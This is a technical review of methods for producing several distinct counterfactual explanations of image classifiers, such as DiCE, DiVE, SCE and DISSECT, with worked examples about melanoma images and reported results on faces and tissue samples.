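# Diverse counterfactual explanations of the variation within a class

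## Why one class may need several counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation explains a trained model's decision by showing a changed version of the input that receives a different decision. For an image classifier, it is usually an edited copy of a photograph that the classifier puts in another class. Melanoma, a skin cancer, shows why one edited copy may not be enough. A doctor may suspect a lesion because its border is jagged, its colour is uneven, it is asymmetrical or it measures more than a quarter of an inch across. A classifier trained on photographs of lesions gives all such lesions the same label, "malignant". It may also respond to something with no medical meaning, such as surgeons' ink marks on the surrounding skin.

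Suppose a classifier calls a lesion benign, and a method edits the photograph until the decision flips. If the edit roughens the lesion's border, a viewer learns that the border matters but has no reason to suspect that pen marks also affect the decision. A second edit that flips the decision by adding only a pen mark would expose this fault. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) make this argument for showing several counterfactuals together. They add that a heatmap, which highlights the influential part of a picture, may point to the lesion but cannot show what change in colour or texture would alter the decision.

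A mode is one distinct kind of member within a class, such as lesions that are malignant because of a jagged border. A spurious attribute is a property that affects the decision but has no bearing on the true class, such as the ink here. In *DifCluE*, Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025) start from the same medical case and ask for a counterfactual for every mode. But in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues warn that a long list of explanations can overwhelm the user, and that conflicting explanations can lead to contradictory readings of one decision.

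### The smallest plausible change

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan that she would have got if she had earned £45,000. Many such statements are true of any refusal, so they favour the "closest possible world", the smallest change that brings about the other outcome. They also recognised that a single explanation can mislead, because the nearest change may involve a fact that the applicant cannot alter, while another that she could alter goes unmentioned.

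To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score, y′ is the score wanted, and d measures how far x′ lies from x. They raise the weight λ until the score comes close enough to its target. Nothing in this expression requires x′ to be possible. When they tried it on a model that predicts law students' grades, the search gave a race variable that can only be 0 or 1 the value −0.65 for one student and 2.02 for another, and they had to clamp it.

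For images, the missing requirement becomes a condition of its own. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the problem, for an image x with a positive score, as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M.

The first condition requires x′ to flip the decision. The second requires x′ to stay on the data manifold M, the thin set of realistic images among all possible pixel arrays. The distance d is measured along M. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*. Turning a handwritten digit by a few degrees changes many pixels, but anyone would call the change tiny.

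Adjusting pixels directly to raise the score of a target class can produce an adversarial example. The method computes which small change to each pixel would raise the score, makes all those changes, and repeats. Dombrowski and colleagues show the result for a face that a classifier labels "not blond". After the changes, the classifier labels the hair blond with high confidence, but the picture looks the same, and the difference between the two versions resembles unstructured noise. They explain that the classifier was trained only on realistic images, so its behaviour is unconstrained in directions that lead away from them, and in a high-dimensional space the steepest route to a new decision very probably follows such a direction.

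The noisy image is still a counterfactual by Wachter and colleagues' definition. They called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and thought that further research was needed before the method could be trusted on images. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial perturbations by requiring a change that a person can understand. That requirement is sensible, but an optimiser needs a computable criterion, and most recent work gets one from a generative model.

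### Generative models and latent codes

A generative model learns from examples to produce new images. It represents each image by a list of numbers, the latent code, and all possible codes form the latent space. A decoder turns a code into an image, and an encoder, where the model has one, turns an image into a code. To make a counterfactual, a method encodes the photograph, changes the code, decodes it and passes the picture to the explained classifier, the model whose decisions are in question. Dombrowski and colleagues follow the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the code z instead of the pixels:

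z ← z + λ ∂f(g(z))/∂z,

where g is the decoder, f now gives the probability of the target class, and λ is the step size. Because every candidate has to pass through g, the search can only reach pictures that the decoder is able to draw. Noise spread over individual pixels is mostly out of reach, and the change that flips "not blond" now shows in the hair.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes a version in which the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number in the code, so each image corresponds to a distribution of codes. During training, the model draws a code from this distribution and decodes it. One term of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. The other rewards keeping the distribution close to a standard Gaussian centred on zero, which discourages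 the model from scattering its codes far apart. A code drawn at random from that Gaussian then has a fair chance of decoding into a realistic image. VAEs suit this work because they can encode any photograph directly, but their images are often blurry, which led Ghandeharioun and colleagues to build on a different kind of model.

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks in alternation. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. Training first updates the discriminator to separate the two better, then updates the generator so that the discriminator errs more often. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) states that, in theory, this process has its optimum exactly where generated images follow the same distribution as real ones.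 In practice, GANs produce sharp images but are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to see all the kinds of member in a class. A plain GAN also lacks an encoder, so to edit a real photograph one must first search for a code that reproduces it, and the reproduction is often unfaithful.

The diffusion autoencoder deals with the reconstruction problem by keeping two codes for each image. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) train an encoder to compress the image into a semantic code of 512 numbers. The decoder starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided at each step by the semantic code. Running those steps backwards from a real photograph yields its noise code, the noise image from which the decoder can rebuild the photograph almost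 exactly. When Preechakul and colleagues kept a face's semantic code and drew new noise codes, only small details of hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed, whereas a new semantic code gave a different person. A counterfactual method can therefore preserve most of the incidental detail by altering the semantic code and keeping the noise code. However, Preechakul and colleagues deliberately omit the VAE's constraint that pulls codes towards a Gaussian, to keep the semantic code as expressive as possible, so there is no simple rule for which altered codes are still plausible.

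Searching in a latent space reduces the risk of adversarial changes but does not remove it. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's score can have spurious local dips even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change is likely to find them. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports that many outputs of earlier latent-space searches were adversarial examples of this kind.

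### Two modes in two dimensions

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a class has more than one mode. The latent code has two numbers, the first for the roughness of the lesion's border and the second for the amount of ink. Benign lesions lie near (0, 0). Malignant lesions form two modes of equal size, one near (4, 0) with rough borders and no ink, and the other near (0, 4) with smooth borders and ink. No training image lies between the two malignant modes.

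The average malignant code is (2, 2), which is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, from each malignant mode and from the benign lesions. A method that moves a benign code towards this average therefore moves it into a region where the data has no lesions. The decoded image might be a blur, or a clear image of a lesion with a half-rough border and half-faded ink. Either can be unlike any real member of the class, and a viewer might conclude that malignancy requires some of both changes.

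Even the smallest change that flips the classification can blend the two modes. Suppose the classifier outputs "malignant" whenever roughness and ink add up to more than 2. From (0, 0), the shortest path to that boundary leads to (1, 1), a distance of about 1.4, whereas changing only roughness or only ink would require moving a distance of 2.

Under the plausibility condition, a code counts as realistic only if it lies within 1 of the benign centre or of a mode. This excludes the blend, and the nearest acceptable codes are now (3, 0) and (0, 3), tied at a distance of 3. Real lesions are rarely equidistant from the two. For a lesion at (0.2, 0), with a slightly rough border, the jagged-border answer is 2.8 away and the ink answer about 3.0, so a search for a single counterfactual returns the jagged border. It does the same for every benign lesion whose border is even slightly rougher than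 its ink is dark. The formula is working as intended, but it returns only the nearest point, so someone who looked only at those lesions would never learn about the class's other mode, the ink.

### Classifier, data or generator

An edited image that flips the decision might explain the classifier, the data or the generative model. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a dataset of circles and squares in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier can separate the two by size alone, and a good counterfactual would show this by turning a small square into a large square. An edit that reflects how the classes differ in the data would instead turn the small square into a large circle. This also flips the decision, but it does not show whether the classifier used size or shape.

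A generative model's training limits which edits can appear in its counterfactuals. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) uses ready-made generators that need not have seen the classifier's training data. Jain and colleagues train their autoencoder on one collection of faces, FFHQ, and test their method on another, CelebA. This is convenient, but a generator that has never seen surgical ink is unlikely to produce any, so a search through its latent space could miss a classifier's reliance on ink. The search could also point to a feature that the classifier ignores. If most inked lesions in the generator's training set also had jagged borders, one step in latent space may add both, and the image would suggest that the classifier relies on the border when it relies only on the ink.

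How realistic an image looks does not determine which of these it explains. Bender and colleagues distinguish image editing, which aims for an attractive picture, from explanation, where an ugly picture that correctly shows the feature the model uses is better than an attractive one that doesn't.

### Five approaches and three measures

The most direct approach is to search around one image for several different changes. According to *XposedMIA* (2026), DiVE (Diverse Valuable Explanations) does this by optimising several changes to a VAE code together and favouring changes that differ from one another. DISSECT trains a generator with several built-in ways to move an image to the other class, using the explained classifier's output during training. DifCluE groups the latent codes of a class into clusters, without information about what the members of each share, and treats every cluster as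 a mode. Other methods look for concept directions, which are vectors in latent space along which decoded images gain or lose one recognisable property, and keep those that shift the decision across a whole dataset. In the remaining approach, people name the concepts in advance, and the method then checks how the decision responds to each.

These approaches differ on two questions. The first is whether a cluster of codes found without labels corresponds to a kind of lesion that a dermatologist would recognise. Naming the concepts first avoids this problem but misses any concept nobody thought to name. The second question is whether the images show what the classifier relies on. This is more doubtful when the classifier plays little part in choosing the changes, as when clusters come from the images and their class labels alone.

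Three measures recur in the experiments. The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision, and it counts adversarial examples as well as meaningful edits. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, using statistics of the features that a standard vision network, Inception v3, computes from each set. A lower FID is better, but it does not show whether the edits changed the right property. Distinctness measures how well a second classifier can identify which of several routes produced a given counterfactual. With two equally common routes, guessing would score 50 per cent, but two routes that only tinted the skin different colours could score close to 100.

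## Searching for several different changes to one image

The classifier being explained stays fixed, so anyone with access to its gradients can search around the same photograph repeatedly. After one search finds a change that flips the decision, a second search that avoids that change may find another. Searching image by image doesn't require anyone to label the modes of the class beforehand, and each change fits the image it explains. For example, a new hair colour might flip the decision for one face, but it can't be applied to a bald man.

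Repeating the same search from different starting points is a poor way to get variety, because the searches often end at the same nearest answer. The methods in this section therefore add something that makes the answers differ from each other, though the definition of "different" varies between methods.

### Distance between answers

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called DiCE for tables of personal data, such as loan applications. Like Wachter and colleagues, they worry that a single answer may leave out a change that the applicant could make more easily. DiCE looks for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together, by minimising

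(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first term penalises any cᵢ that fails to get the wanted decision y, and the second penalises distance from the original x. The third rewards variety. K is a k × k matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), so an entry is 1 for two identical answers and shrinks as they move apart. With two answers a distance d apart, K has ones on its diagonal and 1/(1 + d) in the other two places, which gives

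det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

Two identical answers score 0. The score rises to 0.75 at a distance of 1, 0.94 at 3 and 0.99 at 9, so the term strongly favours separating near-duplicates but gives almost no reward for pushing two answers to opposite extremes once they differ. With more than two answers, a single pair of duplicates makes the whole determinant zero, however varied the rest are.

In the two-dimensional lesion example, a search from (0.2, 0) returned the jagged border at (3, 0), 2.8 away, but not the ink at (0, 3), about 3.0 away. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. With those weights and the plausibility condition still in force, reporting the jagged border twice gives a loss of 0.5 × 2.8 − 0 = 1.4. Reporting one answer of each kind gives 0.5 × 2.9 − 0.96, or about 0.49, because the two lie 4.2 apart. The pair that includes the ink now has the lower loss.

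Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with a single-answer search restarted from random points, using 500 test cases and data on income, credit and bail. Nearly all of DiCE's answers were distinct and flipped the decision. When they requested ten answers on the bail data, most of those from the restarted search were duplicates or failed to flip the decision. On one of the loan datasets, DiCE's answers were up to eleven times as far apart in their continuous features as those of the simpler methods. DiCE's answers were also further from the original case, which Mothilal and colleagues regard as an inherent trade-off. In one set of answers, a defendant would have got bail if charged with a misdemeanour instead of a felony, or if Caucasian. Nobody can act on the second answer, but it would concern anyone checking the model for racial bias.

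They also tried to estimate how much a user could learn from a set of counterfactuals. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, standing in for the user, on the original case and at most ten counterfactuals, then checked how well it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases. It did about as well as LIME, an established method that fits a simple model to 5,000 samples around the case. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes better use of the examples than a person would, and they left the experiment with people to others.

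DiCE is still a reference point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its objective. DiCE's notion of diversity works poorly for photographs, because a face and a slightly shifted copy differ in many pixels and would count as diverse. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review of the field, finds that methods define diversity in several ways. For images, the definition determines whether the additional counterfactuals show anything new.

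### Perpendicular changes in latent space

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues introduced DiVE in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021). The method searches the latent space of a VAE for changes that point in different directions. They call a set of counterfactuals diverse if each one changes different attributes, so adding sunglasses in one picture and a beard in another counts, but adding two brands of sunglasses does not.

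This works only if directions in latent space correspond to attributes, so Rodríguez and colleagues use a variant called the β-TCVAE. Its training objective puts extra weight on a penalty for statistical dependence between the code's 128 coordinates. The aim is a disentangled latent space, in which separate coordinates control separate properties of the image. During training, the researchers also compare features that a pretrained network extracts from the original and reconstructed images, instead of comparing the images pixel by pixel, which makes the pictures sharper. They concede that no method can guarantee recovering the true underlying factors from images alone, and rely on the β-TCVAE's good record in practice. After training, the encoder and decoder stay fixed.

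To explain one image x with code z, DiVE adjusts n change vectors ε₁, …, εₙ at once and decodes each sum into an image x̃ᵢ = D(z + εᵢ). The total loss is

L = Σ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ Σ L_prox(εᵢ) + α L_div(ε₁, …, εₙ).

The counterfactual loss is the usual cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the output ỹ that the user wants:

L_CF = −[ỹ log f(x̃) + (1 − ỹ) log(1 − f(x̃))].

The proximity loss has two parts:

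L_prox = ‖x − x̃‖₁ + γ‖ε‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first part keeps the new image close to the old one. The second tends to leave most coordinates of ε at or near zero, which should mean that few attributes change. The diversity loss compares the directions of the change vectors:

L_div = √( Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) ).

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Without the square, the loss would be lowest for opposite changes, such as more ink and less ink, even though both alter the same property. With the square, opposite changes give the same loss as identical ones, and only perpendicular vectors bring it to zero. In the lesion example, a pure border change (3, 0) and a pure ink change (0, 3) give a loss of 0. Pairing the border change with the blend (3, 3) gives a squared cosine of 0.5, and the loss is 1 because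 it counts the pair once in each order. The cosine ignores length, so DiVE cannot lower this loss by making one of the changes more extreme, as DiCE can.

Perpendicular vectors may still change the same attribute of the image. If several of the 128 coordinates each describe some aspect of a smile, three perpendicular changes could produce three kinds of smile.

### Getting past the obvious answer

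Rodríguez and colleagues call a counterfactual trivial if it only adds or removes the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. To flip a smile classifier by adding a smile is a valid answer, but it gives the developer no hint of what is wrong with the classifier. A change of hair colour that flips the smile decision would reveal a fault. To find such answers, DiVE first estimates how strongly each latent coordinate influences the decision, using the Fisher information matrix

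F = E[ ∇_z ln p(y|z) · (∇_z ln p(y|z))ᵀ ].

The gradient ∇_z ln p(y|z) holds one number per coordinate, which measures how quickly the log-probability of a decision changes as that coordinate moves. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a 128 × 128 matrix, and E averages this over images, their codes and the classifier's two possible decisions. An entry on the diagonal is the average squared effect of one coordinate. Suppose the log-odds of "malignant" were three times the roughness plus the ink. Every gradient would then be a multiple of (3, 1), and F a multiple of

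[9 3; 3 1],

with the rows separated by a semicolon. By this measure roughness has nine times the influence of ink.

The simpler version, DiVE-Fisher, ranks the coordinates by their diagonal entries and divides the ranking into n blocks. Each of the n searches keeps a different block fixed. If Rodríguez and colleagues are right that the most influential coordinates usually belong to the attribute the classifier was trained on, fixing the most influential block rules out the obvious change. For a classifier that relies mainly on ink, that block would contain the fault a developer wants to see. The other searches can still change that block, so the fault may still appear in the set.

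A ranking can also scatter the coordinates of one attribute over several blocks. The second version, DiVE-FisherSpectral, therefore groups coordinates using the off-diagonal entries of F, which are large when two coordinates affect the decision on the same images. It treats the coordinates as points in a network and these entries as the strengths of the links between them. Spectral clustering, which uses the network's eigenvectors, then divides the points into groups so that strong links fall mostly within groups. Each change vector may use only the coordinates of its own group. Since no two vectors share a coordinate, they are perpendicular, and the diversity loss is unnecessary.

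DiVE clusters latent coordinates, not images, so each cluster is a set of coordinates that one search may change rather than a mode of the class. A strong link between two coordinates does not prove that they control the same visible property. In the matrix above, roughness and ink have a link of 3 only because both affect every decision.

For the main experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues needed an automatic way to recognise non-trivial answers. They used a second network, the oracle, which began as a face-recognition model and had seen far more data than the explained classifier. An answer counts as non-trivial if it flips the classifier while the oracle still sees the original attribute. For a classifier trained to recognise "Young" faces in CelebA, the shares of non-trivial explanations were:

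| Method | Non-trivial (%) |
|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1 |
| xGEM+ | 18.6 |
| xGEM++ | 34.6 |
| DiVE | 43.5 |
| DiVE-Fisher | 43.0 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 51.1 |

Progressive Exaggeration uses a GAN that gradually strengthens whatever raises the classifier's score. xGEM+ follows the classifier's gradient through the latent space of an autoencoder with DiVE's architecture, and xGEM++ does the same with the β-TCVAE. The β-TCVAE's more disentangled latent space alone accounts for 16 of the 25 points that separate xGEM+ from DiVE. Ranking coordinates by influence added nothing here, and grouping them added about 8 points.

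The gap was much smaller when people judged the images. Rodríguez and colleagues showed 20 people counterfactuals for all the CelebA attributes and asked whether the attribute was present in each image. People disagreed with the classifier on 38.4 per cent of xGEM+'s images, 38.7 per cent of DiVE's and 41.9 per cent of the spectral version's. The two experiments cover different attributes, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but an advantage of 3.5 points is much smaller than one of 32. The oracle's judgements correlated only weakly with people's (between 0.17 and 0.37).

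The criterion would also count an adversarial example as a non-trivial explanation, because such an example flips the classifier and stays close to the original without changing the attribute as measured by the oracle. As noted earlier, searching in latent space does not rule out such examples. The 51 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of answers that reveal a spurious attribute.

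### Variety from random noise

Diffusion models soon produced much more realistic counterfactuals than DiVE's VAE. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which adds noise to the photograph and then removes it step by step while following the classifier's gradient. The classifier being explained was trained only on clean images, so DiME fully denoises each intermediate image before passing it to the classifier. For the smile task, they report an FID of 3.2 for DiME against 29.4 for DiVE.

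DiME has no term that makes its counterfactuals differ from one another. Its denoising is random, so a new run gives a somewhat different image, which Jeanneret and colleagues present as an advantage. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which evaluates such methods, notes that they are not designed to produce sets of counterfactuals and that the only way to get several is to rerun them with new random seeds.

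The differences between runs may be irrelevant to the decision. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which describes a rival diffusion method called ACE, uses a learned measure of visual difference to compare several answers to the same image. Ten images with the same smile but different backgrounds would score high on this measure. DiME scores 0.213 and ACE 0.110, but part of DiME's lead comes from changes to regions that should stay the same, such as the background.

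### Locking earlier changes

In their 2025 paper on the design of visual counterfactuals, Bender and colleagues propose the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which combines a diffusion model with an explicit rule against repetition. SCE also addresses the local dips in a classifier's score described earlier.

SCE deals with the dips by following the gradient of a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the explained classifier's outputs. Averaging the classifier's own gradient over a neighbourhood of each image would also smooth out the dips, but would take far too long. Bender and colleagues train the surrogate on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, add small adversarial perturbations and discourage extreme confidence. They also change the functions inside the network so that its gradients vary less abruptly. During the search, the surrogate's gradient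 passes through the diffusion model to the image, and SCE restores the original pixels wherever it can at every step to keep the edit small. The search stops when the original classifier changes its decision.

After the first counterfactual, a lock restricts later searches to directions that differ from the earlier changes, both in latent space and in the picture. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second has to keep it and might remove the hat instead. The lock works only if each edit is small. If the first counterfactual for a lesion changed both the jagged border and the ink, the lock would block both, and the second search would have nothing left to find. In Bender and colleagues' ablation, diversity collapsed when they switched off the component that keeps edits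 sparse.

Once SCE has counterfactuals for the whole dataset, it clusters their change vectors in latent space, whereas DiVE clusters coordinates. SCE uses a version of k-means, which assigns each vector to whichever of k centres is closest in angle and then recomputes the centres. It ranks the clusters by the length of their average vector and presents each image's counterfactuals in that order.

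To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues generate two counterfactuals for an image and describe each change by a vector Δ. For faces, Δ records how 40 attribute scores from a separate network differ between the original and the counterfactual. The score is

1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂),

which they report multiplied by 100. Two changes in the same attributes and proportions score 0, and perpendicular changes score 100. Opposite changes would score 200, so adding make-up in one picture and removing it in the other counts as more diverse than changing make-up in one and hair colour in the other. DiVE's squared cosine avoids this.

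They also test whether the flips are adversarial. They train another surrogate from a different random start and count how many of the successful counterfactuals flip it too. The results for two face tasks and for tissue samples that may contain cancer were:

| Task | Method | Flip rate (%) | Also flips the second surrogate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 42.4 |
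| Smiling | ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 19.2 |
| Smiling | SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 72.9 |
| Blond hair | DiME | 92.0 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Blond hair | ACE | 51.0 | 80.4 | 46.6 |
| Blond hair | SCE | 91.0 | 97.8 | 75.5 |
| Tissue samples | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 8.3 |
| Tissue samples | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 18.6 |
| Tissue samples | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 33.6 |

SCE has the highest diversity in all three tasks, but it fails to find any counterfactual for nearly half the tissue samples. It also fails on more smile images than its rivals do. The diversity score excludes these failures because it covers only successful flips. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all attempts that flip both networks. For blond hair, this is 89 per cent for SCE and 59 per cent for DiME. For smiling, SCE is lowest at 75 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for DiME and 97 per cent for ACE.

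The adversarial test also favours SCE to some extent, because SCE searches on a surrogate of the explained classifier and the test uses another surrogate made in much the same way. DiME and ACE search on the original classifier, so they may find a quirk that it has but that both surrogates smooth away. Whether an explanation should include such a quirk is debatable, since it is part of how the classifier behaves, but a user who wants to know which broad features matter would leave it out.

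The pictures give some idea of what the scores mean. For smiling faces, SCE found two ways to get the decision "not smiling". One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black without changing the mouth. For blond hair, one change darkened the hair and another altered masculine or feminine features. The second would interest anyone who suspects that the classifier uses gender. The black outline is harder to interpret but still contributes to the diversity score.

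### A ready-made generator

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) keeps the smoothed surrogate and replaces the parts that need the most computation. SCE needs a diffusion model trained on the dataset, but SCE-LITE-HQ uses general-purpose generators without further training (Stable Diffusion 3 for faces and PathLDM for tissue). It can edit faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, whereas Zeid and Bender ran the other methods at 128 × 128.

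It also shortens each step of the search. Stable Diffusion 3 is a rectified-flow model, which learns to move along a straight line between a clean latent code z₀ and pure noise ε. A point on that line is z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, and the model predicts the velocity v = ε − z₀. Rearranging gives

z₀ = z_t − t·v,

so a single prediction yields an estimate of the clean code. The surrogate can judge the decoded estimate at once, without the complete denoising run that DiME carries out at every step.

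To find another counterfactual, SCE-LITE-HQ adds up the visible differences between the original and the earlier counterfactuals, and blocks the regions where the total is large. Because it blocks regions rather than properties, it prevents the search from darkening the same hair twice, but it would also prevent it from adding lipstick after an earlier counterfactual has changed the smile. A property that affects the whole face, such as age, could still appear twice, once around the eyes and once around the mouth.

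The faster method produces less varied changes than SCE on ordinary faces. Zeid and Bender report diversity of 62.4 for blond hair and 50.8 for smiling, compared with 74.6 and 74.2 for SCE. On tissue samples, the faster method produces more varied changes than SCE, with diversity of 38.9 compared with 32.2.

A method can look more diverse while explaining less, because adversarial changes can go in many unrelated directions. When SCE-LITE-HQ followed the raw gradient of the blond-hair classifier, its diversity rose to 75.5, higher than SCE's own score. However, only 44.4 per cent of the flips carried over to the smoothed classifier, compared with 86.7 per cent when it followed the surrogate's gradient. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) reports a similar trade-off, with more diverse explanations of lower overall quality. A diversity score therefore means little without the flip rate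 and some test for adversarial changes.

### Cost and comparison across images

Every new image needs a new search. For up to K counterfactuals of T steps each, SCE makes up to K × T forward and backward passes through its diffusion model. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, Zeid and Bender measured 32.4 seconds per image for SCE, 27.0 for DiME, 25.1 for ACE and 0.66 for SCE-LITE-HQ. At those rates, 10,000 images would take one processor almost four days with SCE and under two hours with SCE-LITE-HQ. Rerunning the search to get varied counterfactuals multiplies that time. The evaluation of diffusion methods mentioned above needed 92,400 generated images to cover seven classifiers, with only one counterfactual for each combination of photograph and target class.

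SCE-LITE-HQ shows that the speed problem can be solved, but comparing counterfactuals across images is harder. The first counterfactual for one lesion might add ink while the first for another roughens the border, so their order doesn't indicate what changed, and somebody has to look at both pictures to find out. This may not bother a doctor with one patient, but a developer who wants to know how often ink matters across 10,000 lesions has to sort up to 20,000 pictures.

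DiVE's groups of coordinates could make changes comparable across faces if the Fisher matrix is an average over many images, as Rodríguez and colleagues define it. The third change vector, for example, would then move the same coordinates in every face. But their step-by-step algorithm seems to compute the matrix separately from each image's code, in which case the third group for one face might not match the third group for another.

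SCE's clustering of change vectors goes further, because it compares answers from the whole dataset. But it can only sort the answers that the searches found, usually one or two per image before the lock prevents SCE from finding more. If a lesion has no answer in the ink cluster, ink may not affect the classifier's prediction for that lesion, or the search may have missed an answer that changes the ink.

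## Training a generator with several routes to the other class

Counterfactuals would be easier to compare across thousands of lesions if the second change to every lesion were of the same kind. During training, a generator can learn a few numbered routes to the other class, each of which makes one kind of change. For example, route 1 might always roughen the border and route 2 might always add ink. After training, a user supplies a photograph and a route number, and the generator produces the counterfactual without a search.

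The classifier also affects what such a generator learns to draw during training. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduces a method called StylEx, points out that ordinary GAN training doesn't use the classifier, so the latent space may lack the attributes that matter to the classifier's decisions. If training rewards routes that change the classifier's output and penalises routes that repeat one another, the routes should be relevant to the decision and distinct. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built DISSECT on this reasoning, starting from a method that learns a single route.

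### A single route

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, describe their method as a "tuning knob" for the classifier's output. The user supplies an image and a target probability, and the generator returns a version of the image that should receive that probability. Raising the target from 0 to 1 produces a series of images in which whatever the classifier responds to becomes gradually stronger.

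To train the generator, the method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins (steps of 0.1 would give ten) and gives the generator an encoded image and the number of the target bin. The output has to look realistic, and the classifier has to give it roughly the requested probability. Requesting the image's current probability should leave the image unchanged, and reversing a change should restore the original. When the method was used to explain a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, the average heart size in the generated images increased with the requested probability, although the training objective didn't include heart size.

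Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on faces in which everyone who smiled was a man. When they requested "not smiling" versions, 35 per cent of the faces changed gender according to a separate gender classifier, compared with 8 per cent for a smile classifier trained on balanced data. For "smiling" versions the difference was small, at 12 per cent compared with 7. They acknowledge that a GAN trained on biased images reproduces the bias, so some of the change may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

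Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mostly missed the classifier's bias. When asked whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing in explanations of the classifier, they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5 per cent of the time. One reason is that gender changed in only a minority of the images. Another is that a single route has to show all the influential changes together, so an obvious change can hide a subtle one. The workers might have noticed gender more often if it had changed on a separate route.

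### Adding a route number

DISSECT's generator G takes an image x, a desired probability α and a route number k from 1 to K, and produces x̄ = G(x, α, k). As in Progressive Exaggeration, α can take only a few evenly spaced values. During training, the program picks α and k at random for each image and adjusts G to reduce four losses.

The classifier loss compares the requested probability with f(x̄), the probability that the explained classifier gives to the new image:

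L_f = −[α log f(x̄) + (1 − α) log(1 − f(x̄))].

For a requested output of 0.9, the cross-entropy is about 0.33 if the classifier outputs 0.9 and 2.08 if it outputs 0.1. The classifier stays fixed, but its gradient passes back through the image to the generator.

The reconstruction loss requires every route to return the original image when the request equals the current probability:

L_rec = (1/K) Σₖ ‖x − G(x, f(x), k)‖₁.

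The cycle loss covers a trip out and back. After route k has produced x̄ₖ, the same route must be able to recover the original from it:

L_cyc = (1/K) Σₖ ‖x − G(x̄ₖ, f(x), k)‖₁, averaged over the possible values of α.

If a route added ink and also erased a freckle, the freckle would be hard to restore in the right place, so this loss discourages unnecessary changes. The fourth is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic images.

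A generator that receives a route number k may still ignore it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with EPE-mod, their multi-route version of Progressive Exaggeration, which receives k but has nothing that makes the routes differ. In all three experiments, EPE-mod collapsed to one kind of change. Each of the four losses is computed for one route at a time, so a generator that makes the same good change for every k scores as well as one that makes K different changes. If ink is easier to draw than a jagged border, a generator that always draws ink scores better.

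### Guessing which route produced a change

DISSECT prevents this with an additional network, R, which receives an image before and after a change and assigns a probability to each route. R makes one guess for the outward trip from x to x̄ and another for the return trip from x̄ to the reconstruction x̃. Its loss is

L_r = −log Rₖ(x, x̄) − log Rₖ(x̄, x̃),

where Rₖ is the probability that R assigns to the correct route. Training adjusts both R and the generator to reduce this loss, so the two networks cooperate, whereas the generator and discriminator compete.

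Suppose there are two routes and both add the same ink. The best R can do is give each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per guess. With the weight of 2 that Ghandeharioun and colleagues put on this loss for their face experiment, the two guesses add about 2.8 to the total. If one route roughens the border instead, R can learn to tell the routes apart and the loss falls towards zero. A small accidental difference early in training is enough to start the separation, because once R detects it, gradient updates tend to make it larger.

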